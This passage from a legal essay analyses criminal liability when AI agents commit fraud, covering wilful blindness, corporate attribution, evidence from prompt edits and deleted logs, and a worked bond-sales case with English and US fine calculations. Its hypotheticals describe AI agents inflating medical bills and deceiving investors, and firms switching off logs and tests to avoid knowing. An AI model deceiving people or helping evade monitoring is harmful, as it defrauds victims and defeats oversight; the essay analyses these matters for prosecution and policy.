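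English law calls the same idea blind-eye knowledge. In *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris* (2001), a fire had badly damaged a ship whose master did not know how to use its extinguishing system properly. Two other ships under the same management had recently had serious fires. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had known the ship was unfit for sea. The House of Lords found for the owners because even gross carelessness is not knowledge. A person has blind-eye knowledge only if they suspect that the facts exist and deliberately decide not to confirm their suspicion.

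Lord Hobhouse suggested asking why the person did not inquire. The person had blind-eye knowledge if they did not inquire because they did not want to know for certain, but not if they were lazy or believed that nothing was wrong. He was speaking in an insurance case, but the House of Lords had taken a similar approach to crime in *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986). It said that a court may infer knowledge if a defendant did not inquire because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed.

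The English test is easier to satisfy in one way, because deciding not to ask can be enough without any further step to avoid learning the truth. But its requirements for the suspicion itself are harder to meet.

### Suspecting something, or suspecting this

Lord Scott said in *Manifest Shipping* that the suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". A vague feeling that an AI agent may do something unlawful is therefore not enough for wilful blindness. Having read about the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, does not by itself make someone wilfully blind to what their own agents do later.

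How specific the suspicion must be depends on what the offence requires the person to know. In 2015, Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an AI system that had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online marketplace. Abbott and Sarch report that it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an art exhibition. The Swiss authorities accepted that the exhibition had a reasonable purpose and did not prosecute. Anyone who funds random purchases from a marketplace full of illegal goods must suspect that some of them will be illegal. In a US drug case, a person who believes a parcel contains a controlled substance does not need to know which one to be guilty. But someone who suspects only that it contains something illegal, perhaps a passport, is not wilfully blind to drugs.

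Likewise, if the hospital's finance director suspects only that the billing agent "cuts corners somewhere", the director may be reckless but is not wilfully blind to false bills. If the director suspects that the agent is charging for longer appointments than patients had, and cancels the check that would compare billed with actual times, a court could find that the director knew. The director need not have seen a particular bill, because the suspicion is about the fact that makes the bills false.

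Timing also limits the use of wilful blindness, because people can be blind only to facts that exist, and there are no false bills when the director launches the agent. The agent may already tend to inflate bills, however, and a test could reveal this. A director who blocks the test because of a well-founded suspicion might count as knowing about the tendency, but not about any particular bill. Wilful blindness therefore becomes much more useful to a prosecutor once the agent has been running for a while and complaints or odd figures have given somebody a reason to look.

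### Whose blindness counts

Wilful blindness requires the same person to suspect the truth and avoid confirming it, and a company can easily split these between different people. Suppose an engineer suspects that the agent inflates bills but has no way to reach the finance director, who suspects nothing and years ago asked to see only monthly totals. Neither is wilfully blind, because the engineer has not avoided the truth and the director did not suspect it.

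In the United Kingdom, a company shares the guilt of a wilfully blind person only if that person is a directing mind or senior manager. In the United States, the person can be a junior employee, provided the other requirements of respondeat superior are met. In *Bank of New England*, the jury could rely on the flagrant indifference of the whole organisation, which comes closest to treating a company as wilfully blind when no individual in it was. But that case concerned a reporting duty, and applying the same idea to fraud would be a considerable step.

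When knowledge is divided within a company, a prosecutor should ask who divided it and when. If the director asked for monthly totals before the hospital had an AI agent, the request is probably innocent. If the request came a week after the engineer's first warning, the two may be connected. Even an old arrangement can become incriminating if somebody points out what it hides and the director keeps it for that reason.

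### Prompts, reward settings and deletions

In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the experiments, Zoe Rahwan says that a log may show that a user told an AI system to "maximize my profit", but she thinks it is nearly impossible to say definitively whether this was innocent or a veiled command to cheat. That is true of a log that contains only the instruction, but criminal investigators can also use e-mails, drafts, test results, witnesses and evidence of what the person did after the agent misbehaved.

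Investigators learn the most from an agent's instructions when they can compare versions. Suppose the vendor's standard prompt for the billing agent includes the sentence "If the records do not support a code, leave it out", and somebody deleted it from the hospital's version. If the deletion came a day after the agent reported that it could not reach its target, and receipts then rose, the director will need a good explanation. The change history also shows who made the edit, although a junior employee may have typed what a manager dictated.

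When a company trained the agent itself, the reward settings can be evidence of deliberate deniability because they show how much weight the company gave to different outcomes. An energy supplier that stops deducting points for cancelled contracts has changed what its sales agent will learn to do, and someone had to approve the change. The setting alone is ambiguous because engineers also change rewards when training is unstable or the agent learns too slowly. The case would be much stronger if messages about the change discussed expected sales rather than training.

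A rejected safeguard is good evidence because it shows that somebody saw the risk and could have reduced it. Its strength depends on why the company rejected the safeguard. Engineers reject safeguards that do not work, and a company that turned down an expensive filter but tightened the agent's permissions may have acted sensibly. The rejection looks worse if the safeguard was cheap and the stated objection was that it would reduce revenue.

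Investigators need to establish whether the right person received and understood an internal warning. An automatic alert that arrives with 300 others is weak evidence of this. The evidence is much stronger if a director declined a meeting invitation entitled "Billing agent: false codes" and then asked colleagues not to put such things in writing. That request might have a lawful purpose if the director then arranged a meeting about the codes, since innocent people also dislike careless e-mails, but this explanation is hard to believe if nothing happened afterwards.

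Deleting logs may itself lead to charges. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, destroyed many documents in 2001 as investigators closed in. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court reversed its conviction because the trial judge had not properly told the jury it had to find consciousness of wrongdoing. The Court said that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them. Keeping logs for only a short time is therefore not a crime in itself.

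Destroying records can itself be a crime when someone expects an investigation. In the United States, section 1519 of title 18, passed in 2002, carries up to 20 years in prison for destroying records with intent to obstruct a federal matter. In England, section 2(16) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 applies to a person who knows or suspects that an investigation into serious or complex fraud is under way or likely, and destroys documents they know or suspect would be relevant. They are guilty unless they prove that they did not mean to conceal anything. These offences concern what a human did to the records, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone intended the AI agent's original act. Letting an automatic deletion run can be more ambiguous, since the person may have forgotten about it.

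Nils Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which is probably right for companies that keep their logs. Köbis also calls for mandatory delegation logs and for limits on instructions that state only a goal in areas such as finance and healthcare. Requiring the hospital to keep its prompts and any edits to them for several years would cost little, and would remove the excuse that short retention was just a technical choice.

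### Why a company might prefer not to look

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified a reason why honest companies might also avoid monitoring their employees. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) considers a company that is strictly liable for its employees' crimes and gets no credit for monitoring them. Monitoring deters some crimes, which reduces the company's expected fines. But it also uncovers evidence of the crimes that still happen, so the authorities are more likely to discover them. If the second effect outweighs the first, the company saves money by monitoring less.

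Suppose an insurer expects its staff to commit 100 frauds a year using AI agents. The authorities would discover 10% of them and fine the company $1 million for each. Better logs and checks would cut the frauds to 60, but the authorities would then discover 30% of them.

| | Frauds | Discovered | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 10 | $10 million |
| Monitoring, no credit | 60 | 18 | $18 million |
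| Monitoring, fines halved | 60 | 18 | $9 million |

Monitoring prevents 40 frauds but costs the insurer the price of the system and another $8 million in fines. Doubling every fine would discourage monitoring further, because the extra fines would rise to $16 million. Halving the fines for companies that monitor would make monitoring worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million. A full defence for companies with good procedures would have a stronger effect.

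Different numbers could easily reverse the result. If monitoring cut the frauds to 20, the authorities would discover only six, and the insurer would benefit even without any credit. Arlen argues only that strict liability *can* discourage monitoring. The danger seems greater with AI agents, because a complete log may raise the chance of discovery much more than an occasional audit of human staff would.

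The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces the advantage of not looking, but it applies only once somebody suspects a particular fact. A company that wants to stay ignorant therefore does best to dismantle its monitoring early, before there is anything to suspect and when the decision looks most like ordinary cost-cutting.

Lawyers now advise companies to create more evidence of their decisions about AI systems. Cohen and colleagues suggested in August 2026 that in-house counsel consider documenting every decision about an AI system's guardrails before it is made. For tests with reduced safeguards, they recommend recording the risk assessment, the containment measures the company relied on and the people who approved the decision. They think a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to an allegation of recklessness.

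The advice is sound for a company that has been careful, but the document would help a prosecutor. A risk assessment proves that somebody was aware of the risk, so the defence depends entirely on whether taking that risk was reasonable. The prosecutor could also use the approvals to identify whom to investigate. On Arlen's reasoning, a company will follow the advice if it expects credit for thinking carefully, and will be tempted to keep quiet if it expects the document to be used only as evidence against it.

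A company can also use documents to create deniability. It might ask its lawyers to commission every awkward test, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results from prosecutors, and put only reassuring results in the ordinary file. Privilege protects genuine legal advice, but courts do not let people use it to further a crime. A prosecutor should compare the written risk assessment with what engineers were telling each other the week it was written, and check whether the containment measures existed when the test began. The prosecutor could also ask the person who signed the approval what would have happened if they had refused.

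## One case taken through every rule

In the Law Commission's investor example, the employees do not know about the false statements because nobody checks the agent's messages. The Law Commission does not say why nobody checks. The company may have tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to worry, or it may have preferred not to find out. The invented case below fills in the missing facts in four ways.

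A firm has 600 staff and a turnover of £80 million. Its engineers have built an AI agent that sells the firm's bonds to the public by e-mail, and the agent has to raise £5 million between July and September 2026. It reaches the target, but £3 million comes from 400 investors it misled about how safe the bonds are. The bonds turn out to be worthless, so these investors lose an average of £7,500 each.

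- Version A: the head of sales tells the agent to lie.
- Version B: the head of sales sets only the target, after reading tests in which the agent made false claims in 3% of conversations.
- Version C: the firm has arranged that nobody receives test results and nobody keeps logs.
- Version D: the firm tested and monitored the agent well, and the agent had never behaved like this before.

Section 250 and the failure-to-prevent fraud offence were both in force on these dates, and the firm is large enough for the fraud offence to apply. The analysis under respondeat superior assumes that the same events happened in the United States. Slabe's offence is only a proposal, so its row assumes that a legislature has enacted it with a harm threshold below £3 million.

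### The results

An asterisk marks an answer that depends on a disputed legal point no court has settled. The human is the head of sales, except in version C, where it is whoever made the arrangement.

| Rule | A: told to lie | B: knew about the 3% | C: arranged not to know | D: careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing-mind test | Company: probably not guilty. Human: guilty | Company: probably not guilty. Human: probably guilty under section 89* | Company: guilty only if a directing mind suspected the lies*. Human: guilty only if they suspected* | Company: not guilty. Human: not guilty |
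| Senior-manager rule | Company: guilty. Human: guilty | Company: probably guilty under section 89*. Human: the same* | Company: guilty only if a senior manager suspected*. Human: guilty only if they suspected* | Company: not guilty. Human: not guilty |
| Respondeat superior | Company: guilty. Human: guilty | Company: uncertain*. Human: uncertain* | Company: guilty only if some employee was wilfully blind*. Human: the same* | Company: not guilty. Human: not guilty |
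| Failure to prevent fraud | Company: guilty unless its procedures were reasonable. Human: guilty of the base fraud | Company: guilty only if the head was dishonest*. Human: the same, for fraud* | Company: guilty only if somebody committed fraud*. Human: the same* | Company: not guilty. Human: not guilty |
| Slabe's offence | Company: guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions. Human: not covered | Company: probably guilty. Human: not covered | Company: almost certainly guilty. Human: not covered | Company: not guilty if it proves its care. Human: not covered |

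### Version A: the head of sales tells the agent to lie

The head of sales used the agent as a tool and so is guilty of fraud in either country. The firm's guilt under the directing-mind test depends on how much of the bond issue the board left to the head. If the board decided the issue's size and terms, the reasoning in *Barclays* suggests that the head was not the firm's directing mind. If the board handed over the whole issue, including whether to go ahead with it, the firm could be guilty.

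Under the senior-manager rule, the head of sales's role is decisive. Someone who runs the firm's fundraising should easily qualify as a senior manager. Respondeat superior would also apply, because the head of sales was doing their job and meant to benefit the firm.

The failure to prevent fraud offence adds little here, because prosecutors can use section 250. It would matter if a junior salesperson had given the instruction. The firm could then escape conviction by proving, for example, that nobody could change the agent's instructions without a second person's approval and that the salesperson had forged that approval.

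Slabe's offence would also cover version A, but it describes the wrongdoing poorly. The agent did what the head of sales told it to, and a conviction for failing to prevent harm by an AI system would not show that the firm committed fraud.

### Version B: the head of sales has read the tests

If the agent holds 40,000 conversations during the quarter, a 3% rate means false claims in about 1,200, enough to account for the 400 investors. Like the hospital's finance director, the head of sales knows the agent will mislead somebody, but not whom.

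The Law Commission thinks recklessness may be difficult to establish in its own example, because the company might not have foreseen the risk or might reasonably have thought it very unlikely. Somebody who has read the tests can't make either argument. Recklessness then depends on whether it was unreasonable to go ahead, as with the hospital's bills. It probably was if a cheap filter would have caught most of the false claims.

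With this state of mind, the head would be guilty under section 89 of the Financial Services Act if a court accepted that the head, who ran the campaign, had made the statements through the agent. Section 250 would then make the firm guilty too. The firm would probably still not be liable under the directing-mind test, because the head is no more senior than in version A.

The failure-to-prevent offence is less useful, even though the firm did nothing about the 3%. Section 89 is not a base offence, so the prosecution must prove fraud, including that the head was dishonest. The jury might not find dishonesty if the head sincerely thought that 3% was normal for sales staff.

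In the United States, wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. Several appeals courts have accepted reckless indifference to the truth as enough, but those cases concerned statements that people had made or approved themselves. No court seems to have applied that reasoning to someone who knew only an AI agent's error rate. If a court convicted the head of sales, the firm would also be guilty under respondeat superior.

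Under Slabe's proposal, the firm would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The same test report would be strong evidence against it, because the firm had known about the problem and done nothing.

### Version D: the firm was careful

Nobody in version D intended the false statements, knew about them or took an unreasonable risk, so under the four existing rules there is no guilty person and no conviction. The law should accept this gap. The investors can still sue to recover their money.

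The firm would also be acquitted under Slabe's proposed offence, but only by showing that its precautions were reasonable. Existing law doesn't require it to prove anything. A careful firm with poor records could therefore be convicted under Slabe's offence.

If the firm's monitoring reveals the false statements in the sixth week and the head of sales lets the campaign continue, the case looks much more like version A from then on. A prosecutor would want to know how much of the £3 million came in after that.

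### Version C: the firm arranged not to know

Version C is the hardest because it looks so much like version D. Both firms can truthfully say that no employee knew about the false statements. They differ in why nobody knew, but the firm in version C has made sure that there is little evidence of the reason. By contrast, the prosecutor has an instruction in version A and a test report that somebody read in version B.

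Suppose the operations director cancelled the test reports and switched off the logs. Somebody with the power to do both is probably a senior manager, so attributing an offence to the firm may be fairly easy, but proving the offence is harder. A director who suspected that the agent was lying might be wilfully blind. But if the director did both things before the campaign, the agent had not yet lied to anyone, and no court has decided whether suspecting that it tends to lie is enough.

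English law gives the prosecutor two easier options. Knowing that a statement might be untrue is enough knowledge for fraud, and recklessness is enough for section 89. Someone who blocks test results for fear of what they will show is at least aware of a risk. The director could reply that the head of sales made the statements by running the campaign, and the head of sales could reply that nobody had mentioned any risk.

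The five rules differ in how well they deal with this kind of engineered deniability.

The directing-mind test is the easiest to defeat, because the firm only has to keep a handful of people ignorant and can let a less senior manager make the awkward decisions.

The senior-manager rule makes it harder for the firm to avoid liability because it covers the operations director and the head of sales. But a single manager must commit the whole offence, so the firm can still divide the decisions among several managers. If one cancels the reports, another switches off the logs and a third sets the target, perhaps none of them will know enough to be guilty.

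Respondeat superior is the hardest of the existing rules to evade, because any of the 600 employees can make the firm guilty. An engineer who suspected the lies and muted the agent's alerts to keep sales up might be enough. But the rule is weaker when an AI agent does the selling, because hardly any employees need to see the messages.

Under the failure-to-prevent offence, the missing records would ruin the firm's defence but also make it harder for the prosecution to prove the base fraud.

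Slabe's offence handles version C best. The prosecution would have to prove that the agent caused the harm, which it could do without the firm's logs because the 400 investors still have the e-mails. The firm would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions, but it would have no evidence to show the court. Nobody would have to prove why the operations director made the arrangement, and ignorance would not help the firm.

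That is also a weakness of the proposal. A firm that switched off its logs to protect itself would commit the same offence as one that forgot to switch them on, so the judge would have to distinguish them at sentencing. Because the proposal covers only companies that both develop and deploy a system, a firm could also avoid the offence by buying an agent instead of building one. Even the firm in this example might dispute that it developed its agent if its engineers had adapted another company's model. The Law Commission points out that separate companies may supply the data, train the underlying model, adapt it and build the surrounding software.

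### The fine in England

The Sentencing Council's *Corporate offenders* is the guideline for companies that commit fraud, bribery or money laundering. Courts must follow it unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. It has applied since October 2014, and the Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2026* (2026) proposes no change to it.

The court multiplies a harm figure by a percentage that reflects the company's culpability. In fraud cases, the harm figure is normally the gross gain the company made or intended, not the victims' loss. The two amounts are equal here because the bonds were worthless. If the investors had paid £4 million for bonds worth £1 million, they would have lost £3 million, but the calculation would start from £4 million. In version A, prosecutors could argue for £5 million if the head of sales meant to raise the whole target by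 lying.

With a harm figure of £3 million, the guideline gives these fines before any reduction for a guilty plea.

| Version | Culpability | Starting point | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | £9 million (300%) | £7.5 million to £12 million |
| B, if the jury finds fraud | Medium | £6 million (200%) | £3 million to £9 million |
| C, if the prosecution proves fraud | Probably high | £9 million (300%) | £7.5 million to £12 million |
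| D | No conviction | None | None |

Version A is highly culpable because the firm planned the fraud and aimed it at many people. The medium category includes activity that was "not unlawful from the outset", which describes a sales campaign with a lawful target. In version C, a judge could treat the missing logs as wilful obstruction of detection. The guideline gives destroying evidence as an example, and the firm might answer that it never created any. That answer is weak if the firm switched off the logs to obstruct detection.

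The court must also consider compensation for the investors, which takes priority over the fine, and deal with any confiscation of the proceeds. Compensation of £3 million and a fine of £9 million would together equal 15% of the firm's annual turnover. An early guilty plea could reduce the fine by up to a third, to £6 million. The Sentencing Council says the fine must have a real economic impact on managers and shareholders, and that putting the company out of business may be acceptable in some bad cases.

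Missing logs could reduce the fine if the court could not tell which investors the agent had deceived. Where there is too little evidence of the likely gain, the guideline suggests using 10% to 20% of the relevant revenue. If a judge treated the £5 million the agent raised as the relevant revenue, the harm figure would fall to between £500,000 and £1 million, and the starting point for high culpability would fall to between £1.5 million and £3 million. A judge should avoid this reduction by estimating the gain from the investors' e-mails and payments.

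The guideline does not cover the section 89 offence, so a judge sentencing version B for that offence would have to apply the guideline by analogy. It also does not list failure to prevent fraud, although that offence has been in force for more than a year. The closest model it covers is failure to prevent bribery, where it takes compliance into account. A company has lesser culpability if it made some effort, but too little for a defence, and high culpability if it had a culture of wilful disregard and made no effort to put effective systems in place.

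If a judge borrowed those categories and kept the £3 million harm figure, the fine would start at £3 million for a firm with an inadequate compliance programme and £9 million for a firm like the one in version C. The programme would therefore save the firm £6 million even though it had failed as a defence. For bribery, the guideline also allows the court to base the harm figure on what the company saved by not taking precautions. That would be a poor choice here because, if the firm had saved £200,000 by not testing the agent or keeping logs, even a 300% fine would be only £600,000.

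### The fine in the United States

The calculation in the US Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) multiplies a base fine by figures that depend on a culpability score. Judges must consider the result but do not have to follow it. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the investors' loss is $3.9 million.

The base fine depends on the seriousness of the offence. Under the US Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), wire fraud starts at level 7, and having at least ten victims adds two levels. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) add 16 levels for a loss between $2 million and $5 million from 1 November 2026, unless Congress blocks the change. The £3 million loss falls within that band at any exchange rate between about $0.67 and $1.67 to the pound. Assuming the amendments took effect, the firm's offence is level 25.

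The amendments also raised the base fines, but only for offences committed from 1 November 2026. A judge sentencing the firm now would therefore use the new loss table and the old fine table, which together give $5 million. The base fine is the highest of that amount, the gain and the loss, so here it is $5 million. Under the old loss table, the same fraud would have been level 27, with a base fine of $8.5 million. If the firm had committed the fraud on or after 1 November 2026, the base fine would be $7 million.

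A company's culpability score starts at 5. For a firm with 200 to 999 employees, the score rises by 3 if any of its "high-level personnel" took part in the offence, condoned it or was "willfully ignorant" of it. That term expressly includes the person in charge of sales. An effective compliance programme reduces the score by 3, but the firm normally loses that credit if a high-level person was involved in any of those ways.

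| Who was involved, and what the firm did | Score | Multipliers | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a junior employee; effective compliance programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $2 million to $4 million |
| Only a junior employee; no effective programme | 5 | 1 to 2 | $5 million to $10 million |
| The head of sales took part or was willfully ignorant | 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $8 million to $16 million |
| The head took part, but the programme caught it and the firm reported it | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $250,000 to $1 million |

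In version A, the firm faces between $8 million and $16 million, or about £6.2 million to £12.3 million, which is close to the English range. The same figures would apply in version B if a court convicted the head of sales.

A single count of wire fraud would limit the fine to twice the loss, or $7.8 million. Prosecutors could raise that limit by charging e-mails to different investors as separate counts, each of which allows a fine of at least $500,000. They would need 32 counts to be sure of reaching $16 million, and the agent deceived 400 people.

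The investors' circumstances could affect the fine even more than the firm's culpability. If at least 25 of them suffered substantial financial hardship, for example by losing much of their retirement savings, the increase for victims would be six levels instead of two. The offence level would then be 29, with a base fine of $15 million, and the range in version A would be $24 million to $48 million.

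In the last row of the table, the firm looks for crimes and reports them, which cuts its minimum fine under the guidelines from $8 million to $250,000. The firm can keep its compliance credit despite the head's involvement if its compliance staff report directly to the board, had no part in the offence and discovered it before outsiders did, and if the firm promptly told the authorities. Reporting early, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility takes off another 5 points. A firm that has cancelled its test reports and deleted its logs has little chance of qualifying.

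The judge would also have to put the firm in version C on probation, which is mandatory for a company that has 50 or more employees and no effective compliance programme at the time of sentencing. If staff deleted logs on the firm's behalf to obstruct the investigation, the score would rise by another 3 points, and the range would become $10 million to $20 million. Deciding never to keep logs would not raise the score, because the increase covers only obstruction of the investigation, prosecution or sentencing.

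Courts do not use this formula often. They applied these fine provisions to only a third of the 110 organisations sentenced in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the US Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

The guidelines define willful ignorance more broadly than the criminal law defines wilful blindness. A person is "willfully ignorant" if they do not investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to do so. They need not have suspected the truth. A head of sales who saw complaints from investors and never asked about them could be willfully ignorant even if they honestly thought the complaints were mistaken.

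Suppose a junior employee commits the fraud at a firm with an otherwise effective compliance programme. If the head of sales was willfully ignorant of it, the firm gains 3 points and normally loses the 3-point credit for its programme, so its score rises from 2 to 8 and its fine quadruples. This is the closest existing US rules come to punishing a company for engineered deniability. But it affects only the sentence, so in version C prosecutors would still have to find somebody among the 600 employees who committed the fraud.
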